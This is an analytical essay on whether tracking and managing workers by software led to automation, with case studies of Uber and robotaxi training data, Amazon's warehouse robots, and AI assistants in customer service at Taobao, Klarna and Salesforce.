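A ride-hail app selects which driver to offer a trip to, sets the fare, suggests a route and prompts the passenger for a rating. The company can also "deactivate" drivers, or shut them out of the app. Taxi dispatchers, or drivers who had learned the streets, used to do much of this work.

The driver still steers, brakes, watches for cyclists and looks for somewhere to stop as one continuous activity. Because the app does not divide up this work, fragmentation did not make driving easier to automate.

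The app did, however, standardise the trip. Every trip has a request, a pick-up point, a destination, a price and a payment, and software that can offer all this to a driver can offer it to a driverless car instead. *Uber Creates 'AV Labs' To Leverage Data For Future Robotaxi Routes* (Estrada, 2026) explains that Uber's customers can already get a robotaxi or an ordinary car through the same app, depending on what is available nearby. This is an instance of the task-structure mechanism, but it made rides in driverless cars easier to sell without removing the need to build a car that could drive itself.

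The app may also have weakened the case for building driverless cars. Because it gives directions, people who barely know a city can work there as drivers, and more competition for trips tends to hold down pay. Drivers also bring their own cars, while a robotaxi service needs someone to buy its vehicles. Uber's plan with the carmaker Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro involves at least 20,000 vehicles over six years. Uber agreed to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in the two companies, according to Gil (2026), in *Uber's Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area*.

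### What a driver's phone can teach

A driver's phone records the car's position and speed, and the app adds the time of each offer, whether the driver accepted it, where the passenger got in and out, the fare and the rating. The phone's motion sensors can also detect hard braking.

Most of these records are useful for running a fleet. They show how many people want a ride from the stadium at ten o'clock, what they will pay and how long they will wait before cancelling. A robotaxi company needs this information as much as Uber does. But the records leave out the traffic the driver was reacting to, so a car can't learn to drive from them.

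Pick-up points are a partial exception. Stopping for passengers is among the most technically demanding parts of running a robotaxi, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi* (2026). A company could use records of where thousands of drivers stopped outside a station to choose which kerbs its robotaxis should try, but not to train the cars to pull in between a bus and a cyclist.

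In its publicity, Uber tends not to distinguish trip data from detailed recordings of driving. On the recruitment page for AV Labs, its team that gathers data for self-driving companies, Uber cites "data from billions of trips" and says that few companies have more real-world driving data. If Uber had recorded those trips in enough detail to train a driverless car, it would have had much less reason to start fitting cars with cameras.

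### Who taught the first driverless cars

In 2009, Google began the self-driving project that became Waymo, a year before Uber's app carried its first passengers in San Francisco. Google's engineers therefore started work before there were any app-managed drivers to learn from.

Uber founded a self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, in 2015. The unit gathered data with its own vehicles, although Uber already had a huge workforce driving through the cities where it hoped to run driverless cars. Uber's *Power On* describes cars with cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, recording how pedestrians moved. Staff searched the recordings for useful situations, such as people crossing a road, and used them to train the software. They also built simulations from them, varying details such as the pedestrian's speed to produce hundreds of versions of one scene, and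 used the versions that the software failed to identify what to improve. They then staged scenes on a test track and went back to public roads, where the cars collected more data.

Uber's test fleet covered about 5,000 miles a week in early February 2017 and just over 20,000 a week a month later, according to Fortune (2017). Even at the higher rate, it would have needed almost a year to drive a million miles. Uber would hardly have paid for this driving if records from its drivers' phones could have replaced it. In 2018 one of its test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, and in 2020 Uber sold its driverless-car unit to Aurora, a self-driving company.

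Lyft came closer to what the claim describes. In 2020 it said that its self-driving unit was learning from cameras in some of the cars it rented to drivers on its app. The app managed these drivers, and the cameras recorded both the road and the car's path. But Lyft sold the unit to a Toyota subsidiary the following year, before launching a driverless service, so the example doesn't show that the method worked.

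Waymo relied on simulation and on its own cars, which had driven at least 636,000 miles in California by early 2017. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), its researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale trained a system on about 30 million examples of good human driving. Copying these examples was not enough to handle difficult situations. The researchers had to alter some of them so that the car started slightly off course and the system could learn to recover. They also added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. This is the problem of compounding errors again, and more recordings of competent drivers would not have solved it.

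Tesla had far more human driving to learn from. Fortune reported in March 2017 that Tesla had more than 1.3 billion miles of data, including 222 million driven with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. The total was about two thousand times Waymo's California mileage. Most of the drivers were customers on private journeys, and Tesla did not assign their trips or discipline them. Like the farmers who use John Deere's machines, they supplied data without being managed.

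Waymo nonetheless opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, while Tesla began offering some in Austin only in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The comparison is imperfect because Waymo's cars use lidar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on AI trained on camera data. Still, it suggests that a huge amount of data from ordinary driving was neither necessary for a driverless taxi nor enough to produce one quickly.

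### Uber starts collecting driving data

In January 2026, Uber announced AV Labs, which is meant to turn some of the activity from Uber trips into data for the company's partners. In *Accelerating the world's autonomous future* (2026), Danny Guo, a vice-president of engineering at Uber, argues that test tracks and simulations are no longer enough, and that self-driving systems now need to learn from rare and messy situations that turn up only at large scale. Millions of Uber trips take place every hour, at airports and restaurants, by day and night.

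Uber's *Responsibly collecting roadway data* describes how outside operators drive their own ordinary cars fitted with outward-facing cameras and sometimes lidar and radar. Uber stores the footage with the time and location and shares it with selected self-driving companies, which use it to train and test their systems. Uber doesn't blur faces, because eye contact or a quick turn of the head may show that a pedestrian is about to cross.

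That detail makes it less clear whose behaviour the machine is learning. Much of the footage teaches a system to recognise other people on the road and predict what they will do, and a camera on an empty car could record many of the same things. The driver's skill enters the data through the car's movements, for example when the car slows before a pedestrian steps out. Guo says that AV Labs will support planning, which is deciding what the car should do, as well as perception and prediction, so partners may use both the footage of other people and the record of the car's movements.

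Uber planned to deploy 500 Hyundai Ioniq 5 electric cars in 2026 to gather data for partners including Avride, Waymo and WeRide, according to S&P Global's *Uber to deploy 500 Hyundai Ioniq 5 electric SUV with sensors*. People drive these cars on ordinary paid Uber trips. Hawkins (2026), in *Uber is deploying its own self-driving cars again, just not as robotaxis*, reports that Uber started with one car and will give partners the data for free. Uber's finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, estimated that a self-driving company needs at least 10 million miles of data before its first public driverless launch. Uber's target was at least 2 million miles a month by the end of 2026.

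Two million miles a month is 4,000 miles for each of 500 cars, or about 130 a day, which is plausible for a car that carries passengers full-time. At that rate, the fleet would gather Krishnamurthy's 10 million miles in five months. But these are plans, and the news site Parameter reported that Uber expected at least 50 of the cars to be running by the summer. Neither figure shows how many cars were collecting data by the end of the year.

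According to TechRound, Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told TechCrunch in April that putting sensors on drivers' own vehicles "is the direction we want to go eventually." He said the company first had to understand how the sensor kits worked and what each state's rules allowed. If Uber puts sensors on these vehicles, drivers whom the app assigns, rates and deactivates will produce training data for driverless cars during their normal work.

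Even then, the records would not be by-products of management, because Uber does not need lidar to match drivers with passengers. Algorithmic management contributes a large workforce already on the road and passengers whose fares help pay for the miles, which could make driving data much cheaper to collect. Nuro, by contrast, uses its own engineering fleet of 100 Lucid cars for data collection and testing.

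### Would drivers meet enough rare events?

Guo and Krishnamurthy both present Uber's trips as a source of unusual situations, but professional drivers may encounter too few of them for the data to help much. Most trips are uneventful, and good drivers avoid trouble.

Suppose a dangerous situation comes up once in 10 million miles. A fleet driving 2 million miles a month would record it about once every five months, and a system cannot learn much from one example. If each of the 500 cars made 25 trips a day, the fleet would make 12,500 trips, about 0.03% of the roughly 40 million trips, including deliveries, that Uber handles daily. Guo describes the scale of the whole network, but AV Labs would capture very little of it.

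This may be why drivers' own cars appeal to Naga. If 100,000 of them had sensors and each drove 4,000 miles a month, Uber would record the situation about 40 times a month. Developers can also get more data from one recording by simulating variations on it, as Uber's old unit did.

Some failures of driverless cars also involve events that are unusual for one car but not for a city. Estrada mentions that Waymo's cars had trouble when traffic lights failed in San Francisco and illegally passed school buses in Austin. A power cut may affect a driver's route only once in several years, but when it does, hundreds of drivers have to cross junctions without working lights in one evening, and a large fleet with cameras would record how they did it. Even a small fleet would film many school buses, because they are common. Ride-hail data could therefore improve driverless cars in such cases, although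 Waymo was already running a commercial service when these problems came to light.

### Robotaxis and drivers in late 2026

Robotaxis now operate both on and off Uber's app. In January 2026, Waymo was operating in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and planned to expand to more than a dozen other American cities that year. In April, Uber customers could get a Waymo in Atlanta, Austin and Phoenix, according to S&P Global (2026), while Avride supplied cars in Dallas and Motional in Las Vegas. Some of these services began with a person at the wheel.

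In August 2026, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that autonomous vehicles were available on the app in seven cities and would be in 15 by the end of the year (Uber, *Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). One of the additions was London, where Uber and the British company Wayve began offering rides in September with drivers still on board (Lewis, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*, 2026). In the Bay Area, Uber, Nuro and Lucid started testing without safety drivers on 24 November and expected to open the service to the public in early 2027.

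These fleets are tiny compared with Uber's human workforce. In November, Khosrowshahi expected about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on the app by the end of the year and more than 2,000 by 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). In August, he had said that each robotaxi on the app often makes from 25 to just over 30 trips a day. At 30 trips each, 700 cars would make 21,000 trips a day, or about 0.05% of Uber's total. Even in cities with many robotaxis, the cars automate only part of a driver's work. People still have to charge and clean them, and help when one gets stuck.

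The effect on drivers is harder to judge. Uber's trips in Los Angeles and San Francisco, where Waymo competes with it, grew faster in the second quarter of 2026 than in the rest of the United States. This is some evidence that robotaxis had not already taken most of the drivers' business. But Uber (2026) says in its prepared remarks that prices fell most in these and some other cities, because it was using its insurance savings to lower fares. Trips might also have grown even faster without Waymo.

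Trip totals also don't show what happened to individual drivers. If the number of drivers rose as quickly as the number of trips, each would have had no more work than before, and lower prices may or may not have reduced their pay. A proper test would track drivers' hourly earnings and waiting time between passengers in similar cities with and without robotaxis.

Popa (2026), in *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app*, describes Uber's campaign in Washington, DC and New Jersey for a "hybrid network" rule, which would require companies to offer robotaxi rides through apps that also offer rides with human drivers. The campaign suggests that robotaxi companies can do without a ride-hail app, since Uber would otherwise have little need for a law to bring them onto one.

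### Applying the four tests

Whether app management came before driverless cars depends on whether one counts from the start of the cars' development or from their first public rides. Development of Waymo's cars began before ride-hail apps were managing drivers, but the apps had been doing so for about ten years when those cars first carried the public without a driver. The recordings came later still, as Uber launched AV Labs more than five years after Waymo's first public driverless rides.

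When Waymo's robotaxis pick up Uber customers in Austin, they use a trip format that Uber had already standardised for human drivers. There is less evidence that managing drivers through apps supplied the data for driverless cars. Lyft and AV Labs both recorded app-managed drivers at work, but they installed the cameras to develop self-driving cars, not to manage the drivers.

Waymo and Tesla needed neither contribution. Waymo built its own app and collected its own training data, and Tesla learned from its customers' driving. The data may matter more to smaller companies that cannot afford such fleets, and five months of free driving data could save them a good deal of money. They could also start from an existing model. Khosrowshahi mentioned on the August call that the chipmaker Nvidia had just released Alpamayo, a driving model whose trained weights are open for others to use.

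Truck driving is the obvious place to check whether the pattern is general, because American truckers are under close electronic supervision. Since December 2017, federal law has required most long-distance truckers to log their hours with a device connected to the engine, to keep exhausted drivers off the road. The device records when the truck is moving, how far it has gone and, about once an hour while it is moving, its location. These records are even less useful for teaching a machine to drive than those from a ride-hail driver's phone.

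The sociologist Karen Levy, who spent years studying truckers for *Data Driven* (2022), found that trucking companies also used the systems that keep the legally required logs to monitor other things, such as fuel use and hard braking. Levy thought truckers had so far experienced automation more through devices that monitor their bodies, such as cameras that check their eyes for tiredness, than through trucks that drive themselves. Developers of self-driving trucks put their own sensors on their own trucks. Footage from the road-facing cameras that trucking companies install to settle disputes about crashes would be much more useful to these developers than the logs, but the law requires only the logs.

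## Did tracking warehouse workers prepare the way for robots?

Records of where goods are, along with redesigned buildings, have contributed more to Amazon's warehouse robots than records of how people work. Warehouses are where algorithmic management should be most likely to prepare jobs for robots, because the software directs and times physical work item by item, while a ride-hail app does not direct the driving itself. Amazon is a useful example because it tracks its workers closely, has installed more than a million robots, and has published a good deal about them.

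### From the loading dock to the lorry

Delfanti's *Machinic dispossession and augmented despotism* draws on interviews with Amazon workers and managers. Barcodes allow the company to treat goods as information, which algorithms use to assign tasks and monitor workers. When a worker scans an item into a shelf compartment, the scan updates the inventory, and the time between scans shows how fast the worker is going.

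The technology site BTW Media describes what Amazon's main machines do. The table sets them beside the software's part in each step.

| Step | What the software does | What machines do |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | Adds each scanned item to the inventory | A storage system called Sequoia handles containers of incoming goods at some sites |
| Stow | Records which compartment an item went into and counts items per hour | Vulcan arms stow some items, mainly on the highest and lowest shelves |
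| Store | Decides which shelf goes to which station | Mobile robots carry the shelves |
| Pick | Chooses which item to take from which shelf and checks the scan | Vulcan picks from shelves and Sparrow from containers, but people still do much of the work |
| Pack | Matches the items to the order | Some warehouses use packaging machines |
| Sort | Assigns each parcel a destination | Robin and Cardinal arms lift parcels, and Proteus robots move loaded carts |

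Warehouses have automated carrying goods much more than handling them. In October 2026 Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics business, told Ars Technica that most of the company's robots move things and only a few thousand are arms that can grasp an item or parcel. The Chinese business site Huxiu reported the interview in *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026).

### Bringing the shelf to the picker

Pickers used to walk to a shelf, find the item and take it. In 2012 Amazon paid about $775 million for Kiva Systems, whose low robots drive under a shelf, lift it and carry it to a person at a fixed station. This separated the walking from the picking and automated the walking. Software now decides which shelf arrives next. *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* (2023) describes the program that chooses which items on which shelves fill each customer's order.

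The Kiva robots fit the task-structure mechanism only loosely. Walking and picking were parts of the same job until the robots separated them. The robots also don't travel to the shelves as workers did, but bring the shelves to pickers, who stay in place.

The robots needed the item records that workers create by scanning, because the software can't send a robot to the right shelf without a record of what is on each one. But a warehouse that kept these records could have used the same robots without ever timing its workers. Kiva sold its system to other companies before Amazon bought it, so the system did not depend on Amazon's records of its own staff.

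Much of the preparation was physical. The robots follow a grid of coded markers on a floor that is mostly closed to people, and they carry shelves built for lifting. BTW Media points out that much of their reliability comes from this controlled environment.

The robots that brought shelves to fixed stations then made it easier to try a robot arm, because engineers could install cameras, lights and conveyors at the stations. But moving the shelves also made the arm's task harder. Elastic bands across the front of each compartment stop goods from falling out while the shelves are moving, and an arm has to get past the bands to reach the goods. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the Amazon engineers who built Vulcan's stowing system, reports that failure to clear the bands completely is the leading cause of dropped items.

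Amazon has also tried to make the robot's task easier by redesigning the storage container. *The Box Does Half the Picking*, by atomsfrontier, contrasts this approach with Vulcan, a robot that has to work with crowded fabric shelves. Neither approach requires Amazon to know how fast its pickers are.

Workers at the stations now walk less and so repeat the same movements more often. A US Senate committee reported in 2024 that an internal Amazon study of people picking from robotic shelves had set an upper limit of 1,940 movements per ten-hour shift, because more repetition made back injuries more likely. Amazon disputed the committee's interpretation. A separate study found fewer severe injuries at robotic warehouses but 77% more non-severe ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026).

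### How Vulcan stows a book

A person stowing a book pushes the elastic band and the other goods aside with one hand and slides the book in with the other. Hudson and colleagues divided this action among several machines. A worker checks each item and puts it on a conveyor that feeds three robot stations. At each station, one machine turns the item to the correct angle and another hooks the bands out of the way. An arm then pushes the goods in the compartment aside with a thin metal plank, and small conveyor belts in its gripper feed the new item into the gap.

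Splitting the action into parts helped because it let the machines work at the same time, and the plank kept the new item from rubbing against the old ones. But the engineers made these divisions for the robot, and no manager had employed one person to hold the bands and another to push the books along.

Some of management's standards did carry over to the robot. It has to leave every item visible from the front and usually turn book titles outwards, so that whoever picks from the compartment next can find things. The way Amazon had organised the work therefore made a modest contribution, giving the engineers part of their definition of a good stow.

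The robots succeeded in 86% of 100,000 attempts at a working warehouse. In 9% of attempts they failed but kept hold of the item, and in the other 5% they dropped or damaged something or left another problem behind. In March 2025 they averaged 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor.

That comparison is one use for worker tracking unrelated to training. A company that already counts what each person stows knows the rate a robot has to beat. But using robots can also raise that rate. Hudson and colleagues estimate that people would stow 4.5% faster if robots took only the top rows, because nobody would need a stepladder. That would raise the human average to about 254 items an hour and make it harder to justify giving the robots the remaining shelves.

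The version of Vulcan that picks items still passes some work back to people. Between January and March 2025, the warehouse system sent it 6,561 requests. It tried to extract an item 5,157 times and succeeded 4,690 times, which is 91% of its attempts but only 71% of the requests. When the robot cannot find a safe way to pick an item, the shelf has to go on to a person's station, which adds a trip and some congestion. Handover costs like these matter a great deal in the newer economic models.

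### What the robots learned from

Amazon's workers stow items by hand more than 14 billion times a year. That is about 28,000 times the roughly 500,000 stows the robots had done in total when Hudson and colleagues wrote their paper. If a robot could learn to stow from scan records, Amazon would have had far more records than it needed.

The system instead learned to recognise goods behind the bands from computer-generated images and from photographs taken at the robot's station, on which people had marked the objects. Engineers designed the basic movements. A model then learned to predict, from the robots' own attempts, which combinations of item, compartment and movement would work well. Because the robots normally chose safe, similar stows, the engineers had them take a risk or pick a movement at random up to 5% of the time. In one trial, the model's predictions raised the stowing rate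 from 308 to 326 items an hour.

The robot had less information about compartments filled by people than about those it filled itself, because it had only a picture of the former and no record of how far the contents gave way when pushed. On average, estimates from pictures alone were 36 millimetres too low, while estimates that included touch were almost exactly right. Amazon says that simulation was not enough and that it trained Vulcan on physical data that included touch and force.

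Amazon's other robot arms learned in much the same way. One of them, Robin, picks parcels out of a pile. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating large-scale package manipulation via learned metrics of pick success*, trained a model on more than 394,000 of Robin's real picks to predict which attempts would succeed. In a large trial, the model raised Robin's success rate from 92.28% to 93.73%, preventing about one in five failures.

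*ARMBench* (Mitash, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset, released for other researchers, of more than 235,000 picks by a robot arm in an Amazon warehouse. Trained technicians outlined the objects in the images, and an operator watched the picks, labelled the outcomes and sorted out mistakes. Their work became training data, but it was work on the robot, and nobody had recorded it to manage ordinary pickers.

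The ordinary warehouse records in ARMBench are its inventory lists. For each container, these give the expected contents, with descriptions, rough sizes and weights, and often photographs from earlier operations. A robot can use them to work out which of thirty jumbled objects to pick. Workers help keep such lists accurate every time they scan goods into the right place. Their records therefore help automate picking by helping robots identify objects, though they don't show how to pick them up.

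Some robots do learn from people, but usually from people operating the robot. Engineers working on a packaging task at Siemens, the German industrial company, trained a robot on 2,535 recorded episodes, according to *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026). They had to adapt the human packers' method for the robot. A person typically shakes the bag to settle its contents and curls it to fit the package. Operators found both movements hard to make consistently through the robot, and the robot's model struggled to repeat the shaking because it has no memory of what it has just done.

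Even a perfect film of the packers would therefore have included some movements the robot couldn't use. Companies that now put head cameras on factory workers are betting they can overcome this difference between human and robot bodies.

### Measuring work to decide where machines should go

Tracking can also help a company choose what to automate. Krzywdzinski and two co-authors studied a German logistics company with more than 10,000 employees as it brought in a system for measuring manual work. The company's existing software counted deliveries and total hours but gave managers little idea why some sites were slower, so the company had to produce new data to find out.

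Engineers first spoke to local managers, surveyed the workers and drew up a description of each process. Workers then wore sensors for two weeks, while more sensors stood at fixed points around the building. Each sensor produced 3,000 to 4,000 readings a second, which software sorted into movements such as walking, bending and lifting. The resulting maps and totals showed how far people walked, how long they waited and how often they stooped.

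The works council, which represents employees in German firms, reached an agreement with management that made participation voluntary, kept the data anonymous and ruled out monitoring individuals. Some workers still distrusted the system and called themselves "lab rats". Engineers said that people who thought they were being watched sometimes left the sensors off or deliberately slowed down, which would make the records a poor guide to normal work.

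The company used the results to rearrange its buildings, buy new racking and, where the maps showed bottlenecks, buy equipment such as packaging machines. This is one way that tracking workers can lead to automating their tasks, without training a machine on anybody's movements. One engineer said that the team usually saw the likely problems before measuring anything, so the company may not have needed so much data. Managers also promised not to cut staff.

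By contrast, Schaupp found that managers at a German retailer used movement data to automate picking, even as the industry took on more workers. Together, the two cases suggest that movement data helps managers plan where to put equipment more often than it helps engineers teach a robot to grasp.

### Will Amazon need fewer people?

Delfanti and Frey looked for Amazon's intentions in its patents. They found many designs for machines that would watch workers more closely or speed them up, and others that would build workers' activity into the machinery. They concluded that people would not soon disappear from the warehouse, but would increasingly sense and act for the machines. Delfanti's own account of the research, *‘Capitalism’s Wet Dream’* (2020), treats patents as signs of the future the company hopes for. A patent doesn't show that Amazon will build the machine, or that the machine would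 work.

Parts of the prediction have nevertheless held up. At Vulcan's stowing stations, a person inspects the goods and feeds the robots. At the ARMBench station, a person scanned items by hand if the scanners missed a barcode. But Vulcan's sense of touch replaces some of the sensing that people used to do.

By mid-2025, Amazon had more than a million robots and 1.56 million employees, and robots assisted in about 75% of its deliveries, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by The Independent. An order counts as assisted even if a robot only moved the shelf and a person did everything else.

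Later that year, the New York Times reported on internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team expected to avoid more than 600,000 future hires in the United States by 2033. According to AIplusInfo's *AI Robotics*, the documents also included a goal of automating 75% of operations. Amazon replied that the documents reflected one team's view, not the company's overall hiring plans. Avoided hires mean less labour for each parcel, though they are not redundancies. If Amazon handled 50% more parcels with the same number of people, for example, each parcel would need a third less labour.

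The Independent's *Amazon expects to have as many robots as human staff by 2027* links automation to a sharp fall in the average number of workers per warehouse, to 670. This average is only a rough guide to labour per parcel, because it would also fall if Amazon opened more small warehouses.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Amazon planned to more than double its number of robot arms that year and to expand Vulcan in 2027. But by February it had stopped using Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms that it had announced four months earlier, according to Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (2025), a company article that Amazon later updated.

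In October, Amazon also announced its largest Christmas recruitment yet, according to Hale's *Amazon is planning its biggest-ever hiring plan for Christmas 2026 workers* (2026). The two plans are compatible because a company can hire people for December and let them go in January, while a robot bought for the rush would stand idle for much of the year. According to IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026), hundreds of robots do repetitive work at Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, and some staff have moved into technical roles. A senior manager there said the long-term effect on jobs was uncertain.

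### The four tests in the warehouse

The order of events fits the claim that tracking prepared the way for robots better for robot arms than for mobile robots. Amazon's software had been directing people at fixed stations for years before the company added the Vulcan robot arm, but Kiva's mobile robots had created those stations in the first place.

The results of the use test differ by type of record. Robots use inventory records every day, and counts of human output give engineers a target speed. But the published accounts of Vulcan, Robin and ARMBench describe robots learning from images, labels and their own attempts, and give no sign that the robots learned to grasp from pickers' scan times.

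Robots could hardly find goods in a large warehouse without accurate inventory records, but they could manage without workers' individual productivity scores. Early work on robotic picking used small sets of products, as in the competitions Amazon ran for outside teams from 2015 to 2017. The winning robot in 2016 handled about 100 items an hour, compared with about 400 for a person, according to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016). Closing that gap took better hardware and a lot of practice by robots.

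Other warehouses can also buy the results of that kind of development without having tracked their own workers. AutoStore, which sells robotic storage systems, had installed more than 1,950 of them in over 65 countries by the end of 2025. Warehouses across the industry probably need standard containers and accurate stock records, but they don't all need detailed records of workers. The German logistics company had no such records until it set out to make them.

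## Did scripted and recorded customer service lead to automated service?

Customer service fits the claim better than driving or warehouse work because talking is most of the job, and call centres recorded what their agents said. Developers have since trained AI assistants on such records, but the best evidence concerns assistants that help human agents rather than replace them. The Swedish payments company Klarna has explained in some detail how it automated the work of hundreds of agents, and it emphasises clear manuals.

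### How call centres managed their agents

Call centres put workers under software control long before ride-hail apps existed. Jamie Woodcock's *Artificial intelligence at work* (2022), which draws on his fieldwork in call centres, traces this to the automatic call distributor, a system that joins phones to computers and feeds calls to agents. Agents could no longer decide when to dial or how long to pause between calls. In 1999 Phil Taylor and Peter Bain described the result as an "assembly line in the head".

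Once the phones ran through computers, software could count each agent's calls and sales, and time their calls, their breaks and the gaps between calls. Managers used these figures to award bonuses and discipline agents. They also wrote scripts for agents to follow, and kept recordings of calls so that a supervisor could punish a mistake months later.

Software did not replace the supervisors, though. It could show that an agent's calls were too long, but someone had to listen to find out why, and then coach the agent. Woodcock also describes "buzz sessions" that supervisors held to motivate people. Some of the strict rules had nothing to do with computers. One worker told him that managers banned coats on the backs of chairs. But when supervisors scored calls, they produced judgements about which calls had gone well, and developers would later want those judgements.

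In *The Limits of Algorithmic Management*, Woodcock (2021) uses the Italian sociologist Romano Alquati's distinction between control information, which managers use to check on workers, and productive information, which workers create and use to do the work. Woodcock argues that the food-delivery platform Deliveroo collects a lot of control information from its riders, such as locations and timings, but little productive information.

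Most call-centre statistics are control information too. Knowing that an agent's calls last six minutes on average doesn't help anyone answer one. But even if a manager keeps recordings only to catch mistakes, they also preserve how an experienced agent calms an angry customer or works out what is wrong with a router.

### What is in a chat archive

Text chats leave an even fuller record than calls. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, analysed 2.56 million after-sales chats from Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. The data included every message's sender, time and content, the type of problem, any rating the customer gave, and whether the customer came back with the same problem within three days. The researchers could also work out from the timestamps when an agent had left a chat to answer somebody else.

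Such an archive contains nearly everything imitation learning needs, except a record of work done outside the chat. Taobao's agents sometimes have to contact a seller or get a solution approved through another system, and the messages don't show how they do it.

The outcomes are also less reliable than they look. Customers rated only about 15% of the chats, and customers contacted Taobao again about the same problem after 38% of chats. A developer who selected training examples by their ratings would rely on a small minority of customers and might choose many pleasant conversations that didn't solve the customer's problem.

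### Passing on the best agents' methods

The best-known research on an assistant trained on such records is "Generative AI at Work", by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, released as a working paper in 2023 and in final form in 2025. Brynjolfsson and Li (2024) summarise the earlier version in *The Economics of Generative AI*. The three economists had data on 5,179 technical support agents, about 1,300 of whom received an assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Its developers had trained it on millions of successful and unsuccessful conversations. Agents could send a suggestion, change it or ignore it.

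The company introduced the assistant in phases, so the economists could compare agents who already had it with agents who did not. If a software update had made problems easier for all agents to solve one month, both groups would have benefited, and the economists would not have attributed that improvement to the assistant.

Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. The 2025 version puts the gain at 15%, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The least productive or least experienced fifth of agents gained up to 35%. The top fifth gained almost nothing, and their customers were sometimes slightly less satisfied. Within four months, agents who had the assistant did better than agents who had worked more than twice as long without it.

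Brynjolfsson and Li think that the assistant learned the habits of the most skilled agents from successful conversations and passed them on to novices. This would explain the uneven gains, because top agents would mostly have received advice they already followed. When the assistant broke down, agents who had been using it still outperformed those who never had, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions and not just saved time on typing.

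Neither result proves that the lessons came from the best agents. A language model trained on public text is already fairly good at writing clear, polite replies, and that alone would help novices more than experts. To distinguish between these two explanations, the company would have had to give some agents the same model without the training on its own conversations.

Still, this is the clearest case so far of records of service work entering a machine that does part of that work. The machine passed know-how to colleagues and did not replace anyone, since a person still decided what to send. But it could still have reduced the number of jobs. If each agent resolves 14% more problems an hour, a company can handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer agents, though cheaper service might offset this by leading customers to ask for more of it. The data are also older than today's models,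 so they are little help in judging how much a current system could do without the agent.

Alibaba tested a similar assistant in early 2024, this time assigning it at random. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and what to do about it. Alibaba's developers had built it by training the company's Qwen language models on service chats, order details and customer information. For four weeks, 2,895 agents with less than a year in the job could see its suggestions and 3,045 could not.

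Access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify a problem by 7.9% and raised their average rating by 0.042 on a five-point scale. These effects are small partly because agents used the suggestions in fewer than a quarter of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the assistant in every chat would cut that time by 27.6% and raise ratings by 0.184. Customers still came back with the same problem just as often as before.

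When agents who had started with the best ratings used the assistant, their ratings fell and more of their customers contacted the company again. They also spent longer away from each chat while they dealt with others, so Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once. If so, the decline doesn't mean that the training chats lacked the best agents' skill. But the assistant pleased customers without solving more of their problems, which is a poor reason to remove the agent. It also did most of its work at the start of the chat, before any refund had to be approved.

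### From suggesting replies to answering customers

Klarna went further and let an AI assistant answer customers directly. In *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, a 2024 interview by Sequoia Capital, one of Klarna's investors, Siemiatkowski says a team began with disputes, such as when a customer says a parcel never arrived and the shop says it sent one. The team built a tool that helped staff decide these cases faster. About two months after Klarna began using it, he says, the staff had cleared a backlog that had always existed and asked for more cases. The team then moved on to customers' questions.

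ITPro's *Klarna's AI assistant is doing the work of 700 people* reported that the assistant had 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and that Klarna said it was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The 700 was an estimate of how many agents the company would otherwise have needed, not a count of people who had lost their jobs. It implies about 150 conversations per agent per working day, which is plausible only if many were short or agents handled several at once. Siemiatkowski said that Klarna's agents often did have several chats open, and that this was the main reason their chats took 14 minutes on average, compared with two for the assistant.

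Many of the agents worked for outside contractors. Siemiatkowski thought none had lost a job by then, because the contractors had plenty of other clients, but he expected fewer such jobs in the long run.

In May 2025 Klarna started hiring people for customer service again. Siemiatkowski admitted that the company had focused too much on cost, which had lowered quality, according to International Business Times UK's *Klarna Slashed 40% of its Staff for AI*. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had laid off service staff who knew the company well. Klarna replied that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with people.

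Headlines about a retreat were exaggerated, however. OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reports Siemiatkowski as saying that the AI was taking on a growing share of the work. By November 2025, he put its contribution at the work of 853 full-time agents and $60 million in savings. A growing company can hire people for difficult cases while its assistant handles more of the simple ones.

Klarna's accounts show more modest savings. Customer service and operations cost it $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, up 19% from $42 million a year earlier. Active users rose by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. In February 2026 Klarna reported that its headcount had fallen by 49% since the end of 2022, but that figure covers the whole company, and the contractors' agents were never on its payroll.

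The American software company Salesforce has also changed how it presents its results. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he had cut customer support from 9,000 people to about 5,000 (ITPro, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*). *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that AI agents and people were each handling about 1.5 million conversations, with almost identical customer satisfaction. A later Salesforce article, which has the heading "Reshaping, Not Reducing", reports that the AI had 2.6 million conversations in a year and now resolves 63% of customers' questions.

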